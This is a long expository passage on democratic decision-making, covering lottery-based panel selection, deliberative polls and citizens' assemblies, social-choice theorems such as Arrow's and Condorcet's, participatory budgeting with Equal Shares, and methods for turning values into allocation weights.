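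With a single quota, the organisers only need to draw five names from each group. Overlapping quotas are harder, because many lotteries can satisfy them. Suppose the panel must also have five older and five younger members. It could contain one older graduate, four younger graduates, four older non-graduates and one younger non-graduate, or the reverse (four, one, one and four), or something in between. The table gives each volunteer's chance of selection under three lotteries that meet both quotas.

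| Group | Volunteers | Always one older graduate | LEXIMIN | All valid panels equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older graduates | 60 | 1.7% | 6.25% | 3.9% |
| Younger graduates | 20 | 20% | 6.25% | 13.3% |
| Older non-graduates | 15 | 26.7% | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Younger non-graduates | 5 | 20% | 75% | 46.6% |

LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues built, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In this example, it picks a panel with four older graduates three times out of four and a panel with three otherwise. The 60 older graduates therefore fill an average of 3.75 seats, which gives each of them a 6.25 percent chance. No lottery could raise the minimum further, because all 80 graduates share five seats, and that also averages 6.25 percent each.

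A real pool has far too many possible panels for a computer to list them all, so LEXIMIN starts with a few valid panels and works out the fairest lottery among them. It then repeatedly searches for the valid panel that would improve fairness most, adds it and recalculates, until no new panel would help. The last step is a random draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels, so volunteers could count how many they were on, and drew the three digits of the winning panel's number live with lottery machines.

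Earlier algorithms filled the seats one by one and were designed only to meet the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with one of these, LEGACY, on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In the largest pool, 1,727 people competed for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03 percent under LEGACY, compared with 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN. The people LEGACY rarely selected had several traits that were common in the pool, like the older graduates in the example, so the same kinds of people would probably be left out every time.

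LEXIMIN also has weaknesses. The five younger non-graduates in the example each have a 75 percent chance of a seat, so a volunteer who badly wants one has a reason to lie about his degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) proposes an alternative called Goldilocks, which tries to keep everyone's chance from being too low or too high. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that LEXIMIN's lottery also uses only a few of the possible panels, so two volunteers may be certain to serve together or certain not to.

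Their own algorithm gives every valid panel the same chance. It is equivalent to drawing ten names at random and redrawing until the panel meets the quotas, a procedure that is easy to explain to the public. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. People's chances of selection were less equal than under LEXIMIN (last column of the table), but the panels were more likely to be balanced on a trait the organisers had set no quota for.

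A selection algorithm can only choose from people who replied to the invitation. If 97 percent of those invited don't reply, a panel can match the city on age, sex and education and still contain too many people who trust the council or have a free weekend. Organisers can reduce this bias by adding a quota for attitudes, paying participants and providing childcare, but some of it will probably remain.

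### America in One Room

In September 2019, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions their groups had agreed on to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. To test how deliberation affected opinions, the poll also included a control group of 844 people who did not take part in the discussions but answered the same questionnaire as the participants at about the same time.

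Of the 47 proposals, 26 sharply divided Democrats and Republicans. This table shows average support for five of them, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 | 4.72 | 3.30 | 2.39 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 | 6.11 | 8.74 | 9.25 |
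| $15 federal minimum wage | 3.26 | 2.57 | 8.31 | 6.34 |
| A government bond for every newborn | 2.68 | 1.35 | 6.82 | 3.51 |
| Green New Deal | 3.50 | 2.96 | 8.10 | 7.94 |

The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Often both parties moved in the same direction, one further than the other, so they usually didn't meet in the middle. Each party also felt more warmly towards the other. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from about 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

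Fishkin and colleagues also report that people who began at 0 or 10 became less extreme on all 26 proposals. The scale may explain part of this change, since a person at either end can only stay put or move inwards. But the change was larger than in the control group on every proposal, so the scale cannot explain all of it.

A follow-up study, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), found that most of the change in participants' policy views had faded ten months later, and their views no longer differed from the control group's. Yet in October 2020, a year after the weekend, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group. The researchers attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", because participants also followed the campaign more closely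 and knew more about politics.

A gap of 28 points against 4 is surprisingly large for one weekend, and part of it may have existed beforehand. From the start, the participants were more educated and slightly more liberal than the control group, and included somewhat fewer Republicans. The researchers tried to adjust for this by predicting each participant's vote from their starting characteristics, and found that the unexplained support for Biden came mainly from people with moderately liberal views. That makes a real effect more likely, but the adjustment covers only the differences that were measured. The evidence for the change over the weekend is much stronger.

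The fading of deliberation's effects matters less for advice than for civic education. An agency that consults a mini-public wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, and can record their views then. But it cannot assume that the members will still defend their recommendations a year later.

### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would have predicted a different result. His "law of group polarization" holds that people who discuss an issue tend to move further in the direction they already favoured. One reason is that a group leaning one way produces more arguments for that side. Another is that members adjust their opinions to fit in. Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado in 2005 with small groups of liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions,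 the liberal groups had become more liberal, the conservative groups more conservative, and both more uniform.

The Colorado groups were like-minded and had no briefing material or moderator. In Dallas the organisers assigned people to groups at random, gave them arguments for both sides of every proposal and never asked for a show of hands. The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a group's composition and rules matter more than discussion itself. These safeguards are weaker in a jury or an assembly, whose members have to reach a joint position. Ireland's secret ballot removed some of the pressure to conform, but only at the last step.

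Deliberation may also help with voting by making it less common for majorities to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Unequal voices

A panel with the right number of non-graduates may still listen mostly to the graduates. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders cited research on American juries, where white, well-educated men tended to talk more and were more likely to become foreman. She thought appeals to calm, reasonable discussion made this worse, because they let people dismiss speakers for how they talk. In 1996, the philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote that formal argument is a style some groups learn at school and at work, and that a fair discussion should also make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

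Later experiments support part of this criticism. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put people in groups of five to decide how to divide money. Women who were outnumbered spoke much less than their share when the group decided by majority, but the gap closed when the group had to be unanimous. A decision rule that looks neutral can therefore affect who talks, and organisers can choose a different one.

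The usual remedies are facilitators, small tables and evidence in the form of personal accounts. The women who addressed the Irish assembly gave the kind of testimony that Sanders and Young wanted. Software can also help. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how Stanford University's online deliberation platform manages who speaks next and privately nudges people who have been quiet. In Dallas, the later difference in voting intentions came mainly from participants without a college degree. The weekend therefore probably affected them, but this doesn't show that others listened to them.

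Organisers can easily count speaking time and could publish it by sex and education. Influence is harder to measure, since a member who speaks once may change the mind of everyone at the table.

### Who controls the question

Organisers choose the question, the briefing papers and most of the witnesses, so a council could ask a panel how to score welfare applicants fairly without letting it consider whether to score them at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected mainly to the scoring itself.

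In Dallas, an advisory committee whose members held opposing views checked the briefing papers, and most of the proposals came from presidential candidates or other politicians. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is good evidence that the moderators were neutral but weak evidence that the briefing papers were balanced, because participants can't easily notice an argument that nobody has given them. On average, participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right on the economy. A sceptic could attribute these shifts to the choice of proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues agree that a different selection could move people either way.

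The best safeguard is probably to let members call witnesses, ask for new evidence and rewrite the options, as the Irish members did with their ballot paper. This takes time, so it suits an assembly that meets over several months better than a weekend poll.

### The French climate convention

*Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* names France's Citizens' Convention for Climate among the bodies that the Irish assemblies influenced, though it questions whether there is an "Irish model" to copy. President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention in 2019, after a fuel tax set off months of protests. Organisers recruited 150 people by dialling random phone numbers and applying quotas. The members' task was to find ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

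The members met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. They split into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption and work, and lawyers helped turn their ideas into draft legislation. They adopted 149 proposals and rejected a 28-hour working week, with about two thirds voting against it.

Macron had promised to submit the proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct regulation. In June 2020 he rejected three: a tax on large dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour and a change to the constitution's preamble. He accepted the other 146, but ministers and parliament then weakened many of those. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted the constitution to commit the state to protecting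 the climate. Macron promised a referendum on this, then dropped it in July 2021 because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

In February 2021 the members met again and rated the government's response. They gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals.

The 2021 law contains many measures that began as the convention's proposals, though some might have passed anyway. The damage came largely from Macron's promise that there would be no filter, which made every ordinary amendment look like a betrayal. Elected politicians have good reasons to change a proposal, including its cost and the views of people who did not take part, and few democracies would let 150 unelected people write law.

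Many governments make the opposite mistake and promise almost nothing. According to The Brussels Times, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens made 23 recommendations on democracy and technology, including AI, and the European Commission said these would "inform" its work. That promise is too vague for anyone to show that the Commission broke it. A better commitment is to publish an answer to each recommendation by a deadline, with reasons for every refusal. Ireland's three-month limit for the committee came close to this.

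Permanent bodies may also make it harder for a parliament to ignore recommendations, because the same parliament will have to deal with the next panel. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of institutionalised bodies and processes grew from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, most of them local or regional.

### Fishkin's trilemma

James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the Deliberative Poll, thinks such conflicts are built into democracy. In *When the People Speak* (2009), he argued that democracy has three aims that no institution can fully achieve together. They are political equality, where everyone's view counts the same; participation, where most people take part; and deliberation, where people weigh the arguments before they decide.

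A referendum provides equality and participation, but most voters have little reason to study the question. Open public meetings can combine participation with deliberation, but the people who attend are usually better educated and more committed than those who stay at home, so their views count for more. A mini-public combines deliberation with rough equality, but it leaves almost everyone out.

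The French convention shows why that last gap matters. Its members had spent months studying the evidence, but the drivers who would have had to slow down to 110 km/h had neither studied it nor been asked for their views. Their objection was not necessarily ignorant, because even if a mini-public can estimate what people would think after studying an issue, a person can reasonably refuse to be bound by an opinion she doesn't hold.

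Fishkin's claim is a practical one, since a whole electorate could in principle deliberate. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day" shortly before each election. Moving deliberation online reduces the cost. In a Finnish trial that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person, by video with a human moderator, or on Stanford's platform, which automates moderation. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. But about 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, fewer than vote in many towns, and cheaper software does not give other voters a reason to spend a weekend discussing policy.

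Ireland dealt with the trilemma by having the assembly deliberate, parliament turn its advice into a proposal, and then the whole electorate vote. This sequence gives the losers a stronger reason to accept the result than an assembly's vote alone could, but it also lets people who have not deliberated reject the advice. In British Columbia, an assembly of 160 citizens spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems and recommended a new one almost unanimously. In a referendum the following year, 57.7 percent of voters supported it, but the government had required 60 percent. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 percent.

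## How individual judgements become a group decision

British Columbia's first referendum on its electoral system would have passed under a simple majority rule. The result depended on the aggregation rule, the rule that turns individual votes, rankings or judgements into one group result. Every group needs such a rule unless its members all agree, and two reasonable rules can give opposite results from the same votes.

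The case for a simple majority is strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie (*Social Choice Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). British Columbia's rule did not treat the options alike, because it favoured the existing system. That can be reasonable for a constitutional change, but it is a value judgement.

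### Majority cycles

Majority voting may not produce a winner when there are three or more options. Suppose three council members must decide whether their city should use a model to pick welfare applications for investigation, leave the choice to caseworkers or check applications at random.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Caseworkers | Random checks |
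| 2 | Caseworkers | Random checks | Model |
| 3 | Random checks | Model | Caseworkers |

Suppose a group of three must choose between a model, caseworkers and random checks. Members 1 and 3 prefer the model to the caseworkers, members 1 and 2 prefer the caseworkers to random checks, and members 2 and 3 prefer random checks to the model. Every option loses to another by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each member does. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

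A cycle lets whoever sets the order of voting, such as the chair, choose the result. If the council first chooses between the model and the caseworkers, the model wins and then loses to random checks. Whichever option is left out of the first vote will win the second.

If the three members' rankings were random, a cycle would appear in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6 percent. Cycles become more likely with more voters and more options. But real opinions are not random, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several authors who argue that cycles are rare in practice, though researchers have not settled the point.

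### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn individual rankings of more than two options into a group ranking while meeting all of five conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). The difficulty is therefore not limited to majority voting. The table lists the conditions and, for each, a rule that violates it but meets the other four.

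| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any combination of rankings | Majority voting by an odd number of people, used only when their rankings fit along one scale |
| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | A fixed ranking that ignores the votes |
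| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | Copying one member's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two | The Borda count |

The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking. With three options, first place gets 2 points, second gets 1 and last gets 0. Suppose three of five members rank the model first, the caseworkers second and random checks last, while the other two rank the caseworkers first, the model second and random checks last. The model wins with 8 points to the caseworkers' 7. If those two members move the model to last place, it drops to 6 points and the caseworkers win with 7. All five members still rank the model and the caseworkers in the same order relative to each other. The winner changed because two members moved random checks, which nobody ranked first,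 above the model.

The political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That seems too strong, because Arrow's conditions are open to dispute. Arrow considered only rules that use rankings, because he thought it meaningless to compare how strongly different people feel. If members grade each option on a common scale, the group can compare average or median grades, which cannot cycle. This works only if a grade such as "acceptable" means roughly the same thing to everyone. The economist Amartya Sen argued for using further information, such as comparable measures of people's welfare. When allocating kidneys, for example, an agency can compare how many years of life each patient would gain.

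It helps less to loosen the demand for a consistent ranking by letting the group treat A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, while still preferring A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows creates a set of people who decide when they all agree and who each hold a veto. In a committee that works by consensus, everyone belongs to that set. Its preferences never cycle, but it may be unable to choose, which usually leaves the existing policy in place.

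### The discursive dilemma

A group can also contradict itself about the reasons for its decision. Suppose a city asks a panel of three to judge a fraud model, which it will deploy only if the model is both accurate enough and fair enough.

| Member | Accurate enough? | Fair enough? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

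Suppose the members of a group agree that a model should be deployed if, and only if, it is accurate enough and fair enough. A majority may think it is accurate enough and a majority may think it is fair enough, yet a majority may still oppose deploying it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent group judgements if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, treats members equally and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

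Under a premise-based procedure, the panel votes separately on accuracy and fairness and deduces the decision from the results. The city then deploys the model, although two of the three members think it should not. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the panel votes only on deployment, and the city rejects the model. This respects the majority's view of what to do but leaves the panel without a shared reason. If the supplier asks which standard its model failed, the panel has no answer, because one majority thinks the model was accurate enough and a different majority thinks it was fair enough.

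A public agency usually has to give reasons that a court can check, which favours voting on the premises rather than on the conclusion. A panel that only advises could report all three votes so that officials can see the conflict. In either case, the panel should choose the procedure before it votes, because afterwards everyone knows which procedure favours their side.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

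Condorcet also gave an argument for trusting majorities on questions of fact. Suppose three people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98 percent of the time.

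Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that the question has a correct answer, so it gives no reason to trust a majority about whether long waits for a kidney should count more than years of life gained. It also assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 people is right about 2 percent of the time. Finally, it assumes that the judgements are independent once the correct answer is fixed, so that one person's mistake does not make another's more likely.

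A shared AI adviser can break the independence assumption while making each person more accurate. Suppose all 101 people consult a system that is right 70 percent of the time. Each has a 50 percent chance of copying its answer and otherwise relies on their own judgement. Individual accuracy rises from 60 to 65 percent. But when the system is wrong, only about 30 percent of the people are right, so the majority is almost always wrong too. The group's accuracy falls from about 98 to about 70 percent.

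The same adviser would raise a panel of three's chance of being right from 64.8 to 69.2 percent, because individual errors cancel out only slightly in so small a group and little is lost when members copy the adviser. In a very large group, the majority will repeat the adviser's mistakes once more than one member in six copies it. A misleading figure in a shared briefing paper can lead a group astray in the same way.

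Some dependence between members' judgements is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews versions of the jury theorem with more realistic assumptions. Discussion makes judgements less independent, but it can also correct mistakes. Organisers can keep some independence and some of the benefit of discussion by asking members to record an answer before they talk or consult the AI, and by giving different tables different sources.

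The same arithmetic helps with the discursive dilemma. Suppose the city has defined its standards precisely enough that each question has a right answer. Suppose also that each of the three panel members judges each question correctly 70 percent of the time, independently. This table shows how often each procedure reaches the right decision about deployment.

| The model in fact meets | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
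|---|---|---|
| Both standards | 61% | 49% |
| One standard | 83% | 89% |
| Neither standard | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conclusion blocks more bad models but also more good ones, so the better procedure depends partly on whether the city thinks it is worse to approve a bad model or to block a good one.

### Single-peaked preferences

Majority cycles cannot occur when everyone sees the options as points along the same line and has a single-peaked ranking, meaning one favourite, with the other options getting steadily worse in both directions away from it. List and colleagues use energy as an example. Coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but more expensive, and natural gas is in between. People who judge the options by this trade-off may put any of the three first, but none of them will put gas last.

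The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked along one line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The rankings of the three council members above are not single-peaked, because each option is somebody's last choice and so none can take the middle position.

Deliberation might help by getting people to agree on what the disagreement is about. List and colleagues tested this with rankings from nine Deliberative Polls on 13 issues. For each issue, they looked for the left-to-right order of the options along which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, then calculated the share of participants who did.

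| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | +14.1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | +11.6 |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | −0.6 |

The biggest rise, from 52 to 80 percent, came on whether the towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. The three issues with no overall gain were New Haven's airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state, which people had long argued about. Participants who knew the most at the end gained about 15 points on average and the others about 5, so learning probably played a part, although people who learn more may differ in other ways. Agreement on a first choice rose on only four of the 13 issues, so the gains did not come simply from participants coming to agree.

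This is good evidence that deliberation can organise opinion, but nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas. Even before deliberation, every issue had an option that no rival could beat, so the polls contain no example of deliberation removing a cycle among the top options. PoliSciData's *Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom* summarises a 2021 paper by Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy that questions how far deliberation improves group preferences.

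Arranging opinions along a single scale can also leave some out. If the briefing papers present welfare fraud as a choice between flagging 5, 10 or 20 percent of applications, members' opinions may seem to fit that scale, but a member who objects to scoring people at all cannot express that view on it.

### Strategic votes and strategic speech

The examples so far assume honest voters. In the Borda example, the two members who prefer the caseworkers can get their way by falsely ranking the model last. Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person dictates the result or somebody will sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

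The theorem does not establish how often this happens. To gain by misstating their preferences, voters usually need a fair idea of how others will vote, which is easier to have on a small committee than in a referendum. When preferences are single-peaked and the group picks the median favourite, a member to the right of the median gains nothing by claiming to be further right, because the median does not move.

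Premise-based voting is meant to make the group state its reasons, but it can also tempt members to misrepresent their own views. For example, Member 2 of the fraud-model panel thinks the model is accurate but unfair. By voting that it is inaccurate, that member can reverse the majority on accuracy and stop the deployment.

People can also be strategic about what they say before a vote. An official who wants to deploy a model may keep quiet about a test it failed. In 2006 the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen modelled committees whose members hold private information, debate and then vote. They found that a unanimity rule can support fully honest debate only if everyone knows that all members always want the same thing. Any other voting rule can support fully honest debate whenever unanimity can, and majority rule can also support it in some cases where unanimity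 cannot.

In experiments by Karpowitz and colleagues, requiring unanimity helped outnumbered women to speak, but it may also give some members more reason to hide what they know. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing test results themselves and letting members question witnesses from opposing sides, so that no one member controls an important fact.

### The Method of Equal Shares

A budget is easier to divide fairly than a yes-or-no decision, because it can pay for several projects. Cities that let residents vote on spending usually fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Suppose ten residents have 10,000 Swiss francs to spend. Six support projects A, B and C, and the other four support only D.

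| Project | Cost (CHF) | Supporters | Cost per supporter (CHF) | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 6 | 400 | Funded | Funded |
| B | 3,600 | 6 | 600 | Funded | Funded |
| C | 3,900 | 6 | 650 | Funded | Not funded |
| D | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 | Not funded | Funded |

Under the usual rule, the six residents who support projects A, B and C get 9,900 francs' worth of projects, and the four who support D get nothing. The Method of Equal Shares, which Dominik Peters and two other computer scientists introduced in 2021, gives each resident 1,000 francs of virtual money to spend only on projects they support. The six first buy A, which costs the least per supporter, for 400 francs each. They then spend their remaining 600 francs each on B and cannot afford C. The other four spend 1,000 francs each on D.

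Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, give the general rule for votes that express different degrees of support. If uᵢ is voter i's support for a project and bᵢ the money that voter has left, the project's price q is the number that solves

cost = sum over all voters of min(q × uᵢ, bᵢ)

The method buys the project with the lowest q, deducts each supporter's payment and repeats until no remaining project is affordable to its supporters. Money may be left over, so cities need an extra rule for the remainder. If D cost 5,000 francs, for example, its four supporters could not buy it and 4,000 francs would remain unspent.

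A cultural foundation in Winterthur, Switzerland, has combined the method with deliberation. Each year its Kultur Komitee (culture committee), a few dozen residents recruited by lot, distributes roughly CHF 400,000 to local projects. In 2024 the members voted online, and the method spent half of the budget. They then reviewed its choices, vetoed none and halved one grant. Small groups ranked other projects to allocate the rest. The committee funded 35 projects, 18 through the method and 17 through deliberation according to Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*. (Yang and Scheurer give the two figures the other way round.)

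In a survey, 62 percent of respondents called the method very fair and 23 percent somewhat fair. Most also wanted to keep the equal split between voting and deliberation, but the organisers had set it as the default. One flaw in the design was that the most popular projects won their money in the vote and never came up for discussion. Some members were also unsure whether to vote for what they liked or for what the city needed.

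In 2025 the committee used both kinds of judgement on every project. Its 38 members agreed on eight goals, such as reaching many people and supporting newcomers, and gave each a weight. Half of the virtual money went to the members in equal shares and half to the goals in proportion to their weights. A small group for each goal discussed the projects and awarded points on that goal's behalf. Each member then distributed 20 points individually. A project was funded only if the virtual money of the members and goals backing it covered its cost, and everyone could see a receipt showing which members and goals had funded each project.

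The committee funded 43 of 121 projects for CHF 378,901. Funding the highest scorers instead would have paid for 35 projects using the individual votes or 33 using the group points. Yang and Scheurer also report that the chosen projects served the eight goals better, with a total score of 86.0 against 68.5 and 71.0. All three totals average about 2 points per project, so the gain came from funding more and smaller projects. The comparison cannot separate the effect of Equal Shares from that of combining individual and group votes, because neither alternative used Equal Shares or combined the votes.

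Some members voted strategically. They had seen the groups' results before casting their own votes. One stopped giving individual points to personal "heart projects", another removed every project that already had strong group support, and a third ignored those with no chance. Ten of the 32 people who answered the survey said the algorithm had influenced their decisions. Hiding the group results until everyone had voted would have made strategic voting harder, but members would have learned less from one another.

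Several members also said they did not understand the calculation, though some trusted it anyway. The receipts could have helped, but the organisers presented them in a hurry at the end of a long day. Yang helped design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation, so an outside evaluation would be useful before a city adopts the process for larger sums.

### What deliberation can change

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings. Deliberation can make the combinations that cause problems less common. The polls suggest that it does this best on subjects people have not yet thought much about. They give little reason to expect the same effect on an old controversy such as abortion, where opinions were probably organised long before an assembly met.

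Discussion can also change the options. The council members who could not choose among a model, caseworkers and random checks might find that they all accept random checks for most applications and caseworkers' judgement for the rest. But a new option can start a new cycle, so more discussion does not always bring a group closer to a decision.

Deliberation cannot remove the incentive to misreport a preference or conceal a fact, and it may give skilled speakers more opportunities to do so. Choosing the decision rule early can help, while members still don't know which rule will favour them. Winterthur's committee set the weights of its goals before it received any applications, which made it hard for anyone to adjust them to suit a favourite project.

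A panel considering three or more options should publish how many members prefer each option to each of the others. If a majority prefers one option to every other, officials have a clear majority view to follow or reject. If the majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, two thirds of the panel may prefer another option to whichever one officials choose, and officials will have to defend their choice on its merits.

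## Turning values into weights and rules

Each time a donor dies, a transplant network has only hours to decide who gets the organs. It therefore has to settle in advance how to choose between patients, and write the answer as a rule that a computer can apply. The rule is usually a score in which each criterion has a weight. Few people could say offhand whether waiting time should make up 12 or 20 percent of the score, so the network needs a way to turn what people care about into weights.

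### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) in the 1970s to derive weights from simple comparisons. A participant compares two criteria at a time, rating how much more important one is than the other from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). For example, a participant might rate a patient's medical urgency 3 against survival after the transplant and 5 against waiting time, and rate survival 2 against waiting time.

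| | Urgency | Survival | Waiting time | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Waiting time | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the three ratings in each row, takes the cube root, and divides each result by the sum of the three. (Saaty used the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.) Suppose patient A scores 1.0 for urgency, 0.4 for survival and 0.2 for waiting time, and patient B scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. A ranks first with these weights, by 0.76 to 0.65, but B would rank first with equal weights, by 0.80 to 0.53.

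AHP includes a check on whether a person's answers are consistent. Someone who rates urgency at 3 times survival, and survival at 2 times waiting time, should rate urgency at 6 times waiting time, but this participant said 5. To measure the mismatch, the analyst multiplies the ratings in a row by the three weights, adds the products and divides by that row's own weight. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of criteria, and these give 3.004. Half of the excess over 3 is the consistency index, about 0.002. Saaty divided this by the average index of tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria, which gives a consistency ratio of about 0.003. He advised asking people to reconsider when the ratio exceeds 0.10. If the participant had said waiting time was twice as important as survival and kept the other two answers, the ratio would be about 0.14.

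Passing the check only means that the answers agree with one another, so someone who knew nothing about kidneys could pass it. The scale can also force a person to be inconsistent. Anyone who rates A at 5 times B and B at 5 times C should rate A at 25 times C, but the scale stops at 9.

Another objection to using AHP to score the options themselves is that adding a copy of one option can change how the original options rank, as Belton and Gear showed in 1983. Suppose a city compares two clinic sites on cost and access, with equal weights. Site B is 4 times as good on cost and site A is 3 times as good on access, so B wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If the city adds site C, identical to B, the method divides each criterion's points among three sites. A now wins with 0.356, while B and C get 0.322 each. An agency can avoid this by using AHP only for the weights and scoring each option on a fixed scale.

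Asking how important a criterion is also makes little sense without saying how much of it is at stake. Ten years of waiting may matter more than a small difference in survival, while a week may matter less. The US transplant network faced this problem when it ran an AHP exercise on kidneys in 2022, as Larkin reports in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. Its questions compared short patient profiles instead of abstract criteria, and one profile was "a very nearby candidate". Four days after the exercise opened, the organisers changed the description to say that the other patient was a very long flight away.

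Averaging a group's answers can hide disagreement. If half of the group answers 9 and the other half answers 1/9, the geometric mean is 1, so the group appears to think the two criteria are equally important, although no member does. In the kidney exercise, opinions varied within each group of participants, and many comparisons came out as moderate preferences or ties.

### Learning a rule from people's choices

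In AHP, people judge criteria. Another approach is to show them particular cases, record whom they would choose, and fit a model to those choices.

Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that delivers surplus food to organisations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time and local poverty. The researchers used each participant's answers to build a model of their preferences, which the participant could inspect. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings into a list of recommendations. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt the models represented their beliefs, and that the process improved how the food was distributed.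 But the comparisons could not settle how many votes donors should have relative to recipient organisations, so people had to decide that separately.

Rachel Freedman and colleagues applied the idea to kidney exchange in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In an exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and several sets often tie. The researchers asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, and used the choices to break ties, so the number of transplants stayed as high as before.

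Their statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each type of patient a weight. The chance that a person chooses type i over type j is

wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If participants choose young light drinkers over young heavy drinkers 80 percent of the time, the model gives light drinkers 4 times the weight of heavy drinkers in that age group. The model estimates what people chose, not whether they chose rightly. Many doctors and ethicists would object to ranking patients by how much they drink, and surveying more people would not resolve that objection.

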